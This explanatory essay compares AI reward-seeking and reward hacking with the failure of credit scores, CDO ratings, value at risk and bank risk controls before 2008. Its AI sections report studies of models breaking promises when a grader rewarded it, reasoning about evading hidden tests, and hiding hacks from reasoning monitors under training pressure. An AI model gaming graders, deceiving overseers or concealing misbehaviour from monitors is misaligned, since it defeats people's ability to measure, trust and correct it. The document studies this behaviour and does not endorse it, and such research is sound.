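Banks pay people who already want money, but an AI system need not want its reward or even know about it. Training might produce a model that repeats whatever scored well, like the video-game AI that kept going to the end of the level. Or it might produce one that works out what will score well and does that, which researchers call reward-seeking. When the scoring changes, a reward-seeker will adapt to the new rule, while a model that has only learned habits will carry on as before.

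The two are hard to tell apart because both score well in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds and had a language model turn each into about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, news articles and company memos. They then trained two copies of the model on these documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred double ones, and the other learned the reverse. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared their code.

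Suppose the first copy uses single quotation marks 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap of 40 percentage points shows that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. A negative gap would show the opposite. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because, if they had mentioned only the grader, a model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and adopted the grader's style to please them.

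Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified that party. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

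They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the leadership wanted the task finished | 24% | 9% |
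| Gap, in percentage points | 16 | 78 |

Comparing the early and late versions shows the effect of more training. The late version was more dishonest than the early one when it believed dishonesty would be rewarded, and more honest when it believed honesty would be. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Someone who tested the late version only when it believed the grader valued honesty would have judged it more trustworthy than the early one.

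vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It probably had far less of this training than o3, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

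Other researchers are trying to predict when reward-seeking will emerge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how well it scores together predict its spread better than how common it is alone. For a common training method that compares several attempts at the same task, the report gives the growth of a behaviour in each batch as

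Δθ = κη × π × Ā

θ is the behaviour's weight in the model, on a logarithmic scale, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is their advantage, meaning how much better they score on average than the alternatives. Suppose a useful habit appears in half of all attempts and has an advantage of 0.1, while reasoning about the grader appears in one attempt in a hundred and has an advantage of 0.5. The habit initially grows ten times as fast (0.05 against 0.005), even though reasoning about the grader scores better. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally.

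More varied training may favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose 10,000 training steps are divided equally among ten kinds of task. A habit that is useful for only one kind gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets ten. Working out what the grader rewards is useful for every kind, so it can be reinforced on all 10,000 steps in both cases. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy mathematical model, finds that with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, the variety that developers usually add to prevent narrow habits could encourage reward-seeking.

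Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups. They hope that identifying the pressures behind a misaligned trait will help developers deal with its cause.

The loan officers in New England were also reward-seekers by Højmark and colleagues' definition. They read the new pay scheme's formula and acted on it, so approvals jumped as soon as the scheme began and stayed at the higher level all year. If the officers had only been repeating whatever had earned them money before, we would expect approvals to change gradually as the bonuses came in.

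But pay and training reward work differently. A trader keeps his bonus, so he can gain from a loan even if the bank later fails, but a model has nothing to keep. Training changes what the model tends to do, including when nobody is scoring it, whereas a bonus can leave a loan officer's character much as it was. The New England bank could undo its mistake by restoring fixed salaries, but a developer who discovers a badly chosen reward has to train the model again. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining may not work on a reward-seeker. It might only teach the model what the new grader rewards.

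## How credit scores, ratings and risk figures stopped measuring risk

Paying staff for loan volume would have done less harm if the people who bought, rated and supervised the loans had noticed the loans getting worse. Most of them never met a borrower and relied on credit scores, the ratings of the securities that held the loans, and each bank's estimate of what it could lose on a bad day. These measures had seemed to work for years before they failed. They failed for different reasons, and only some of the failures resemble what an AI system does when it optimises a proxy.

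### How a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, while advising the Bank of England, he remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down when the authorities use them for control. British officials had found a fairly steady relationship between interest rates and the growth of the money supply, but it stopped holding after they began using it to guide policy.

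The American economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason in 1976 why such measures can fail. Data about people's behaviour reflects the rules they were living under. If the rules change, people change what they do, and a model that fitted the old data perfectly can make very inaccurate predictions, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. For example, a lender might find that people who pay their phone bills on time also repay their loans. Once applicants learn that it lends on this basis, careless people will pay their phone bills on time for a few months before they apply, and paying on time will predict repayment much less well.

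A measure can also fail when nobody changes their behavior in response to it, because it is noisy. If luck accounts for half of the variation in a score, people who score 40 points above average are, on average, only about 20 points above it, so a lender that picks the top scorers will get riskier borrowers than it expected. A measure can also fail because conditions change, as when a model built on years of rising house prices is used while prices are falling.

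People who react to a measure may not be trying to fool anyone. Under the selection model described earlier, lenders who check less outgrow careful ones without anyone planning it. If buyers look only at credit scores, most loans end up worse than you would expect from their scores. We can call this gaming by selection. In knowing gaming, someone works out how to raise the number and then does it. Only knowing gaming resembles an AI that plans how to get a high score, though gaming by selection also has a counterpart in AI training.

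### Borrowers just above and just below 620

FICO, the standard American credit score, ranks borrowers by their chance of missing a payment, or worse, in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and higher scores mean lower risk. The score uses a person's credit history but not their income or assets, so it never measured whether they could afford a particular house. Careful lenders asked borrowers for that information separately.

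Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for evidence that lenders had stopped checking borrowers carefully. Investors who bought pools of mortgages were wary of loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620, a cutoff from guidelines issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, but a lender could sell the first borrower's loan more easily. If being able to sell loans makes lenders careless, they should check borrowers less carefully just above 620 than just below it.

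The data covered more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans to borrowers who had given little proof of income, Keys and colleagues found more than twice as many securitised loans just above a score of 620 as just below. The loans just above the line defaulted more often within two years, by between half a percentage point and one point against an average default rate of about 5%, although they should have been very slightly safer. Borrowers with full paperwork had a similar cutoff at 600, but the default rate did not jump there. This would make sense if lenders had made fewer enquiries of their own about borrowers just above the cutoffs, since those enquiries add less when the documents already show the borrower's income.

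Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders checked less carefully above the 620 cutoff but dispute the reason. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders to look harder at applicants with low scores, and lenders' software used the same cutoffs. Checking costs money, so it makes sense to check riskier applicants more carefully. An applicant scoring 619 therefore gets a more thorough check than one scoring 621, whether or not the lender means to sell the loan.

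The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sold. Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitised loans, so they could not use it to check whether this share jumped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders had kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and again at 660, but the share sold did not. The cutoffs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

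Keys and colleagues also cite the laws against predatory lending that New Jersey and Georgia passed in 2002 and 2003. These laws made loans harder to securitise, and the jump in the number of loans at a credit score of 620 was smaller until the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws aimed to reduce defaults directly and had no measurable effect on the share of loans sold.

In a later paper, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig defend a narrower claim, that securitisation affected screening in the subprime market for loans with little paperwork. They argue that analysing these loans together with those sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hides the effect, because the two markets were separate. Bubb and Kaufman reply that 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to buyers in both markets at different times. They also object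 to studying only loans with little paperwork, because the amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of its screening.

Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger case about the 620 cutoff. Defaults do jump there, but the jump is weak evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, and a difference of one percentage point or less would be far too small to explain the crisis. It also does not look like deliberate gaming, since no lender needed to raise anybody's score. The cutoff is still a small example of how a good measure can mislead when people rely on it. Borrowers just above it were riskier than those just below because lenders used the score to decide how carefully to screen them.

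### A default model that stopped working

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) provides better evidence that lenders changed their behaviour. It examines securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. As securitisation grew, the interest rates on new loans depended more and more on information that a lender could write down and pass to a buyer, such as the credit score. A statistical model of default, fitted to loans from the years with little securitisation, predicted too few defaults among later loans. The errors were worst for borrowers with low scores or little paperwork, about whom a lender would have learned most by asking questions.

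Scores can stop measuring risk even when every score is accurate. Suppose that half of the applicants with a score of 620 have steady jobs and default 4% of the time, while the other half have shaky jobs and default 16% of the time. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs, and 90% of the people it approves have steady ones. Their default rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 16% = 5.2%. A lender that sells its loans approves everyone, and its default rate is 10%. An analyst who fitted a model to the first lender's loans would expect 5.2% from the second lender's too, because the scores are identical.

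This is an example of the Lucas critique. The earlier relationship between scores and defaults depended on loan officers turning away people with good scores but bad prospects, as the New England officers did before their bank paid them for volume. Lenders gamed the measure mostly through their selection of borrowers, because they only had to stop paying for information that loan buyers did not reward. Falling house prices would also make a model predict too few defaults, but they do not explain as easily why its errors were concentrated among borrowers whom a loan officer would have sorted by asking questions.

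### False entries in the loan records

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that intermediaries selling mortgages misstated the borrower's housing equity (the home's value minus the debt owed on it) in 7% to 14% of loans. The misreported loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans.

Suppose a $300,000 house has a mortgage of $240,000 and a second mortgage of $45,000 that the sale documents leave out. The owner appears to have 20% equity but actually has 5%. If the price falls by a tenth, the investor believes that the owner still has $30,000 of equity to protect. In fact the owner owes $15,000 more than the house is worth and may well stop paying.

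The most likely explanation for the misreporting is that at least some intermediaries did it knowingly. Piskorski and colleagues found it in securities from every reputable intermediary. They also conclude that it probably happened late in the chain of sales, which suggests that somebody earlier had the right information. The high default rate does not prove that anyone lied, because an undisclosed second mortgage makes a loan riskier even if a clerk lost the record.

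The false entries may have contributed little to the crisis. *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta piece discussing an earlier version of the study, argued that deception in the marketing of these securities had little or no effect on what investors decided to buy. If so, honest records would have prevented few of the losses, even though the false entries were deliberate.

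### How re-slicing magnified small errors

To judge a pool of loans, a rating agency had to estimate how often the loans would default and how often they would default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses a small example to show that the method for making safe securities out of risky loans also made the results very sensitive to these estimates.

Take two loans of $1 each, which default independently with a probability of 10%. Pool them and issue two slices of $1. The junior slice takes the first loss, so it fails if either loan defaults, and the senior slice fails only if both do:

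senior = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

junior = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Few people want a security that fails 19% of the time, so an arranger can pool this junior slice with one from a separate pair of loans and slice the pool again. The new senior slice fails only if both junior slices fail, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%. It looks almost three times as safe as the original loans, even though it is made from the worst parts of two pools. CDOs built from the lower tranches of mortgage pools worked the same way.

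Now suppose the analyst was wrong and the loans default 20% of the time. The senior slice fails 4% of the time, the junior slice 36%, and the re-sliced security 13%. An investor who thought the re-sliced security was much safer than a loan now holds something riskier than he thought the loans were.

Loans can also fail together. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting, and in the tenth, when house prices fall, a 55% chance. The average chance of default is still 10%.

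| Chance of failure | Each loan | Senior slice | Junior slice | Senior slice made from two junior slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent loans, 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 3.6% |
| Independent loans, 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% | 13% |
| A good year | 5% | 0.3% | 9.8% | 1% |
| A bad year | 55% | 30% | 80% | 64% |
| Average of nine good years and one bad | 10% | 3.3% | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| All four loans always fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

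The bad years double the re-sliced security's average risk, from 3.6% to 7.2%, although the average loan is no riskier than before. An analyst with data only from good years would estimate the security's risk at 1%, but in a bad year it would fail 64% of the time. In the last row, slicing does not reduce risk.

Coval and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a more realistic simulation. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, where each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and built a second-round security from the middle slices of all 40. The middle slice of that security earned a AAA rating. When they raised the bonds' default probability to 7.5%, that slice dropped to the lowest investment-grade rating. At 10%, it lost half of its expected value. The top slices of the original pools were far less affected, so slicing a second time caused much of the fragility.

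Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so the agencies had little data on how such loans behaved when house prices fell. The ratings were wrong because conditions had moved outside the range of that data. The arrangers' own losses on the slices they kept support this explanation. But errors in a risk model also affect which securities arrangers make. If a model underestimates how often certain loans fail together, securities made from those loans look like bargains for their rating, and arrangers will make more of them even if they don't know why they sell so well.

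### Ratings more generous than the model

The agencies did not always follow their models either. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model supported. According to their 2009 draft, the agency adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment across all the deals was 12.1 percentage points.

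| | AAA share according to the model | AAA share the agency granted |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth of CDOs with the lowest share under the model | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest share | About 85% | 85.3% |

The CDOs with the biggest upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An analyst's judgement can improve on a crude model, but if it had done so here, those CDOs should have been safer. Neither the experience of a CDO's manager nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. Only 1.4% of the AAA slices issued up to March 2007 met the agency's own limit on default risk for that grade, and most of the rest met only the limit for the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that AAA slices would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed its model and its standards.

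Rating agencies may have inflated their ratings to compete for fees. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, according to Coval and colleagues. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares the assumptions Moody's and Standard & Poor's made about the same CDOs and finds that an agency raised its ratings when its rival had made more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. This suggests that the agencies were matching each other's leniency, because slices with two ratings should have been safer if arrangers had merely shopped for the most generous agency.

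The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed more than two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones. So the agency was knowingly gaming the ratings only in a limited sense. It must have known that it was granting more than its model supported, but its analysts may have thought the extra was harmless.

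The arrangers were more like an AI optimising against a known reward. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they could try out different collateral and slice sizes and see the likely rating before they applied for one. An arranger could therefore search for the cheapest pool that would pass without needing to understand housing risk.

### What value at risk cannot see

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio is estimated not to exceed with a given probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day value at risk at 99% is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred. The figure sets no limit on how much more. Compare a portfolio of shares with a trader who insures other firms against a crash that happens on one day in 500:

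| | Usual day | Worst day in 500 | 99% value at risk | Average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Gains or loses up to $10 million | Loses $15 million | $10 million | About zero |
| Crash insurance | Gains $0.5 million | Loses $400 million | None | Loses $0.3 million |
| Ten times as much crash insurance | Gains $5 million | Loses $4 billion | None | Loses $3 million |

The insurance loses money on average and could ruin the bank, but its value at risk is zero because the crash is rarer than one day in a hundred. The figure stays at zero even if the bank sells ten times as much. A bank that limits its traders by value at risk and pays them on annual profit therefore encourages this kind of bet. A trader may see this and exploit it. He may also find that insurance earns steady profits and draws no objection from the risk department, in which case the gaming happens by selection,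 without any intent on his part. Super-senior slices had a similar pattern of payoffs, and some banks left them out of their risk figures.

The value-at-risk figure also depends on the bank's honesty. Under the international Basel standards, a bank calculated the figure with its own model, and regulators required it to hold capital against trading losses equal to three times the ten-day figure. A bank with a true figure of $100 million needed $300 million of capital, but only $240 million if it reported $80 million.

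Regulators checked the reports by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its reported value at risk. Up to four exceptions in a year brought no penalty. Beyond that, the multiplier rose in steps, reaching four at ten exceptions. At worst, the bank that reported $80 million would later have to hold $320 million, only $20 million more than if it had reported accurately. This made underreporting attractive to a bank that was already short of capital.

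In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks under-reported their risk, using reports from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's 99% value-at-risk figure is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure on 1% of trading days, which is 0.63 days on average in a 63-day quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
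|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate figure | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Before the crisis, the banks' risk figures were, if anything, too cautious for such calm markets. The jump in 2007 may simply mean that markets had become more volatile than the models allowed for, in which case the banks calculated the figures honestly but got them wrong.

Honest mistakes, however, should not depend on how much a bank stands to gain from them. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after controlling for differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. The link was stronger when the bank's share price had recently done badly, which makes raising new capital harder. It was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress,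 which is when regulators most need the figures to be informative.

Weak banks might also have had weak models, so Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the line between four and five exceptions. The fifth exception brings much of the extra scrutiny, so a bank has more reason to avoid its fifth than its sixth. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. This is good evidence of gaming unless the quality of banks' models also changes abruptly at the line, which seems unlikely. Banks with little capital may have chosen gentler assumptions, because a rise in market volatility, which should raise value at risk, raised their reported figures by less than it did at other banks.

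Of the numbers that failed, value at risk is the best example of a bank as a whole knowingly gaming a measure. The banks seem to have weighed an immediate saving against a possible later penalty, as a planner would. But statistics cannot show intent, and a risk team that always picked the more convenient of two defensible assumptions would produce much the same pattern without thinking of it as cheating.

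### Reward hacking in AI systems

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking a formal definition. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation. Let J(π) be the expected total of the true reward under that policy and J̃(π) the expected total of the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the system has two available policies, π and π′, for which

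J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π)

In other words, by switching from π to π′ the system can score better while doing worse.

Suppose a lender can be careful, brisk or reckless, and its proxy for profit is the number of loans.

| Policy | Loans made (proxy) | Profit (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | $5 million |
| Brisk | 140 | $6 million |
| Reckless | 200 | −$10 million |

Going from the careful policy to the brisk one raises both loans and profit, but going from brisk to reckless raises loans and destroys profit, so loans are a hackable proxy for profit. If the lender could rule out the reckless policy, the proxy would be safe for choosing between the other two. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which policies the system can carry out, and a more capable system can usually carry out more of them.

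Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can adopt any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Unlike the earlier theorem about omitted features, this result holds even if the proxy leaves nothing out. However, it shows only that such a change exists, not that training will find it.

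The definition does not require intent, so it covers both deliberate gaming and gaming that arises through selection, which reinforcement learning easily produces. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports consistent reward hacking across various open models and training settings. Some models that learned to hack also behaved very badly on unrelated tests, though this varied by test.

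There is also evidence that AI models can game a measure knowingly. OpenAI has published the reasoning one of its models wrote while working on an impossible coding task. The model considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch what it had done. This is about as plain a record of gaming a measure as any bank document could be. It fits the finding described above that a late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it thought the grader rewarded.

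Written reasoning like this gives developers an advantage over bank regulators, but they can lose that advantage by using the reasoning as a measure. Google examined a case of this in a small training run that was not part of any released model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published alongside Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

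| | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions that indicate hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown by about a quarter, but someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grading process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

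A regulator who charges a bank for the risk it reports has the same problem, because the bank can lower the charge by taking less risk or by reporting less of it. The causes may differ, however. The banks in Begley and colleagues' study under-reported most when they had most to gain, which suggests a motive. Google's model may not have hidden anything deliberately. If training penalises hacks that the model mentions more heavily than hacks it does not, selection alone will make unmentioned hacks more common.

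A developer that doesn't grade a model's written reasoning removes one pressure on the model to leave hacking out of that reasoning, but perhaps not all of them. In the experiments with open models, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, though unrelated to honesty, produced models that hacked while their reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly.

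## Why risk officers, limits and boards did not stop the losses

Besides using ratings and risk models, banks employed people to question the traders' decisions, and governments employed others to do the same. UBS, Lehman Brothers and Citigroup all had such people, but still lost so much that UBS and Citigroup needed government rescues and Lehman went bankrupt. Goldman Sachs had much the same controls but cut its mortgage risk in time. Comparing these firms is a good way to apply the response test, which is whether a bank changes course when the evidence changes.

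### What each control was meant to catch

| Control | What it did | What it was meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Trading limits | Capped a desk's risk, usually by value at risk and sometimes by dollar amount | A desk betting too much |
| Risk officers | Measured risk independently of the traders, and approved unusual deals and higher limits | Bets that paid the desk but endangered the bank |
| Internal audit | Tested whether the other controls worked | Broken or ignored procedures |
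| Board of directors | Decided how much risk the whole bank should take, and could dismiss the chief executive | Managers endangering the bank |
| Government examiners | Reviewed the bank's risks and controls, at the largest banks from offices inside the bank | Dangers to depositors and the financial system |

Suppose a desk has a limit of $30 million and wants to make a trade that would take it to $40 million. The head of the desk asks a risk officer, who can refuse, allow a temporary excess or raise the limit. If the risk officer refuses, the head of the desk can appeal to senior executives, who can overrule the risk officer.

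A risk officer can fail to stop a bad trade because he never hears about it or misjudges it, because he objects and is overruled, or because he could stop it and doesn't. Better information would help an officer who lacks the facts, and more authority would help one who keeps being overruled. Neither does much for people who already have the facts and the authority but don't act.

### UBS and the positions missing from its risk reports

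UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion on American mortgages and related debt in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of this, $21.7 billion, came from super-senior slices of CDOs. The bank explained what had happened in an April 2008 report to shareholders. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, UBS's own lawyers and internal auditors prepared the underlying investigation with help from outside firms. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) later confirmed the investigation's conclusions in all relevant respects. The commission was not entirely neutral either, since it supervised UBS and acknowledged that supervisors had also missed the danger.

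UBS's directors wanted the investment bank to catch up with its rivals, but they also wanted little risk. Super-senior slices seemed to satisfy both demands. Traders could borrow cheaply from the bank and earn a small margin on each slice. The bank charged them the same rate for every asset, however hard it would be to sell. If the margin was 0.1 percentage points after hedging, $1 billion of slices would earn only $1 million a year, but $50 billion would earn $50 million. UBS held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis. If the bank had charged its traders more to fund assets that were hard to sell, the margin might have disappeared.

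The CDO desk hedged many of the slices by buying protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses. The bank's risk staff treated these slices as fully hedged and left them out of the totals they sent to senior managers. A $1 billion slice with 3% protection shows the problem:

| Fall in the slice's value | Protection pays | UBS loses | Exposure in the risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | Nothing | None |
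| 10% | $30 million | $70 million | None |
| 40% | $30 million | $370 million | None |

The hedge worked for small losses, which were the only ones UBS thought possible. UBS's write-downs on super-senior slices came to about 43% of the $50 billion. UBS had also bought protection from specialist bond insurers, but had not allowed for these insurers being weakest when the CDOs they had insured were failing.

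Other controls missed the slices too. Risk officers reviewed the hedges one deal at a time, after the desk had acquired the slices, so a refusal could not have prevented the purchase. Most business lines had no dollar cap on their holdings. In March 2007 a senior risk committee rejected firm limits on balance sheet size for the time being, and UBS did not introduce them until the middle of the year. The bank's stress tests used mild scenarios because staff had discarded harsher ones as unrealistic.

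UBS had some warnings. In May 2007 it decided to close Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund business it had set up, after losses on subprime securities. Internal auditors analysing those losses told the risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO slice could deteriorate much faster than an ordinary AAA bond. The committee asked for a thorough review of the investment bank's positions, which arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, the desk bought or kept more super-senior slices in the second quarter of 2007. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the CDO and mortgage teams asked for higher limits that year while UBS's own analysts were warning about subprime. But those analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so a manager who read all their work might still have kept the slices.

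The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bonuses, or that risk officers had seen the danger and ignored it. These findings fit the routine model. But traders pressed risk officers every day for quick and favourable decisions, and the commission thought this had encouraged the officers to check as little as they could.

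### Lehman Brothers and its rising limits

Lehman's most important limit was on what it called risk appetite. Financial Training Partners, a training firm, describes this as an estimate of what Lehman could lose without endangering staff pay or shareholders' returns. Anton Valukas, a lawyer appointed by the bankruptcy court to investigate why Lehman failed, found that the firm raised this limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion (*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, 2010).

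Lehman had decided to make more long-term investments with its own money, particularly in commercial property. When the subprime market weakened, its executives expected the trouble not to spread and saw a chance to take business from frightened rivals. International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits* describes this as a conscious decision to "double down".

In May 2007 Lehman and a partner agreed to buy Archstone, a large owner of apartment buildings, for about $22 billion. Lehman's commitments included a $2.3 billion stake that it hoped to resell quickly. It left this stake out of its risk-appetite figure until August, when including it put Lehman over its limit. Lehman then raised the limit. Its stress tests left out its property and private equity investments. Between the end of 2006 and early 2008, Lehman's less liquid assets doubled, from $86.9 billion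 to $174.6 billion.

Michael Gelband, who ran Lehman's bond business, and Madelyn Antoncic, its chief risk officer, both warned against taking so much risk, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC). Gelband left in 2007, and Lehman moved Antoncic to a job dealing with regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman, also knew that the firm was exceeding its limits. Valukas told Congress in April 2010 that the agency had simply acquiesced.

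Lehman's executives had the information that UBS's executives lacked. They treated the limit as a description of how much risk they wanted, and raised it when they wanted more. Of the three cases, Lehman is the closest to an AI system that can edit its own constraints. But Valukas concluded that the business judgment rule protected the executives' decisions about risk, however bad, and he did not find that they had betrayed the shareholders by taking these risks.

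### Citigroup's super-senior slices and Richard Bowen's warnings

Citigroup had about $43 billion of super-senior exposure by the autumn of 2007. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) how this happened. The OCC had its own conduct to defend, but its account includes some embarrassing details.

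About $25 billion of the exposure came from promises called liquidity puts. Citigroup's securities business created CDOs and financed their top slices with short-term debt that came up for renewal every few weeks or months. Citibank promised to provide the money if investors refused to renew. The early CDOs contained good assets, and the promises seemed safe. Citigroup later filled the CDOs with riskier subprime securities, but the documents its committee used to approve the puts did not cover the decline in quality. When investors stopped lending in August 2007, Citibank had to take on the slices.

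After Citigroup capped the New York desk's CDO business, a London desk reportedly built up a similar exposure through derivatives in 2006 and early 2007. The cap applied only to the New York desk, so it did not limit Citigroup's exposure as a whole. Late in 2007, the OCC learned of London exposures much larger than those it had seen on risk reports earlier in the year.

Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, said he did not learn about the super-senior holdings until September 2007. But he told the FCIC that $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention. He also said a warning of a one-in-a-billion chance of loss would not have been useful. So simply telling him about the holdings would not have helped. Somebody would have had to persuade him that the AAA rating was wrong, and Citigroup's risk officers didn't think it was. Prince said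 they told him house prices would have to fall 30% nationwide before the bank had a problem.

Richard Bowen's warnings were about a different part of Citigroup, its consumer lending business. He was a chief underwriter there, responsible for checking the quality of mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders and mostly resold. In June 2006 he found that about 60% of the loans he reviewed broke Citigroup's own rules or lacked required documents. He reported this repeatedly, but the share rose to over 80% in 2007. On 3 November 2007 he emailed his warnings to Robert Rubin, a senior director and former Treasury secretary, along with the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the chief auditor.

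Bowen testified at the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Commission Hearing* (2010) that Citigroup then cut his staff from 220 people to two. Rubin told the commission that the company had acted promptly on the email, and Citigroup said it had investigated. The dispute matters less for the CDO losses, since the loans Bowen complained about did not cause them and he sent the email a day before Prince resigned. But by then he had been complaining for more than a year, and Citigroup had kept buying the loans.

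### Goldman Sachs and other firms that changed course

In December 2006 Goldman's mortgage desk lost money for about ten trading days in a row. The losses were small for a firm of its size, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting on 14 December, where senior managers decided to reduce the firm's mortgage risk. Goldman sold what it could and bought protection against losses on much of the rest. By February 2007 it stood to gain overall from a fall in subprime securities. The Senate inquiry found that this bet reached $13.9 billion in June and that Goldman's bets against mortgages earned $3.7 billion that year. Losses on other mortgage holdings reduced the mortgage department's total to about $1.2 billion.

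Goldman noticed the problem quickly partly because it valued its holdings at market prices every day and had separate staff check the traders' figures, so a fall in prices appeared at once as a loss. This also makes the case harder to interpret, because even traders who care only about this year's bonus have a reason to respond if their reported profits fall as soon as the market does, as the insider model predicts. But the finance chief and other senior managers made the decision to cut risk, which fits the shareholder model better.

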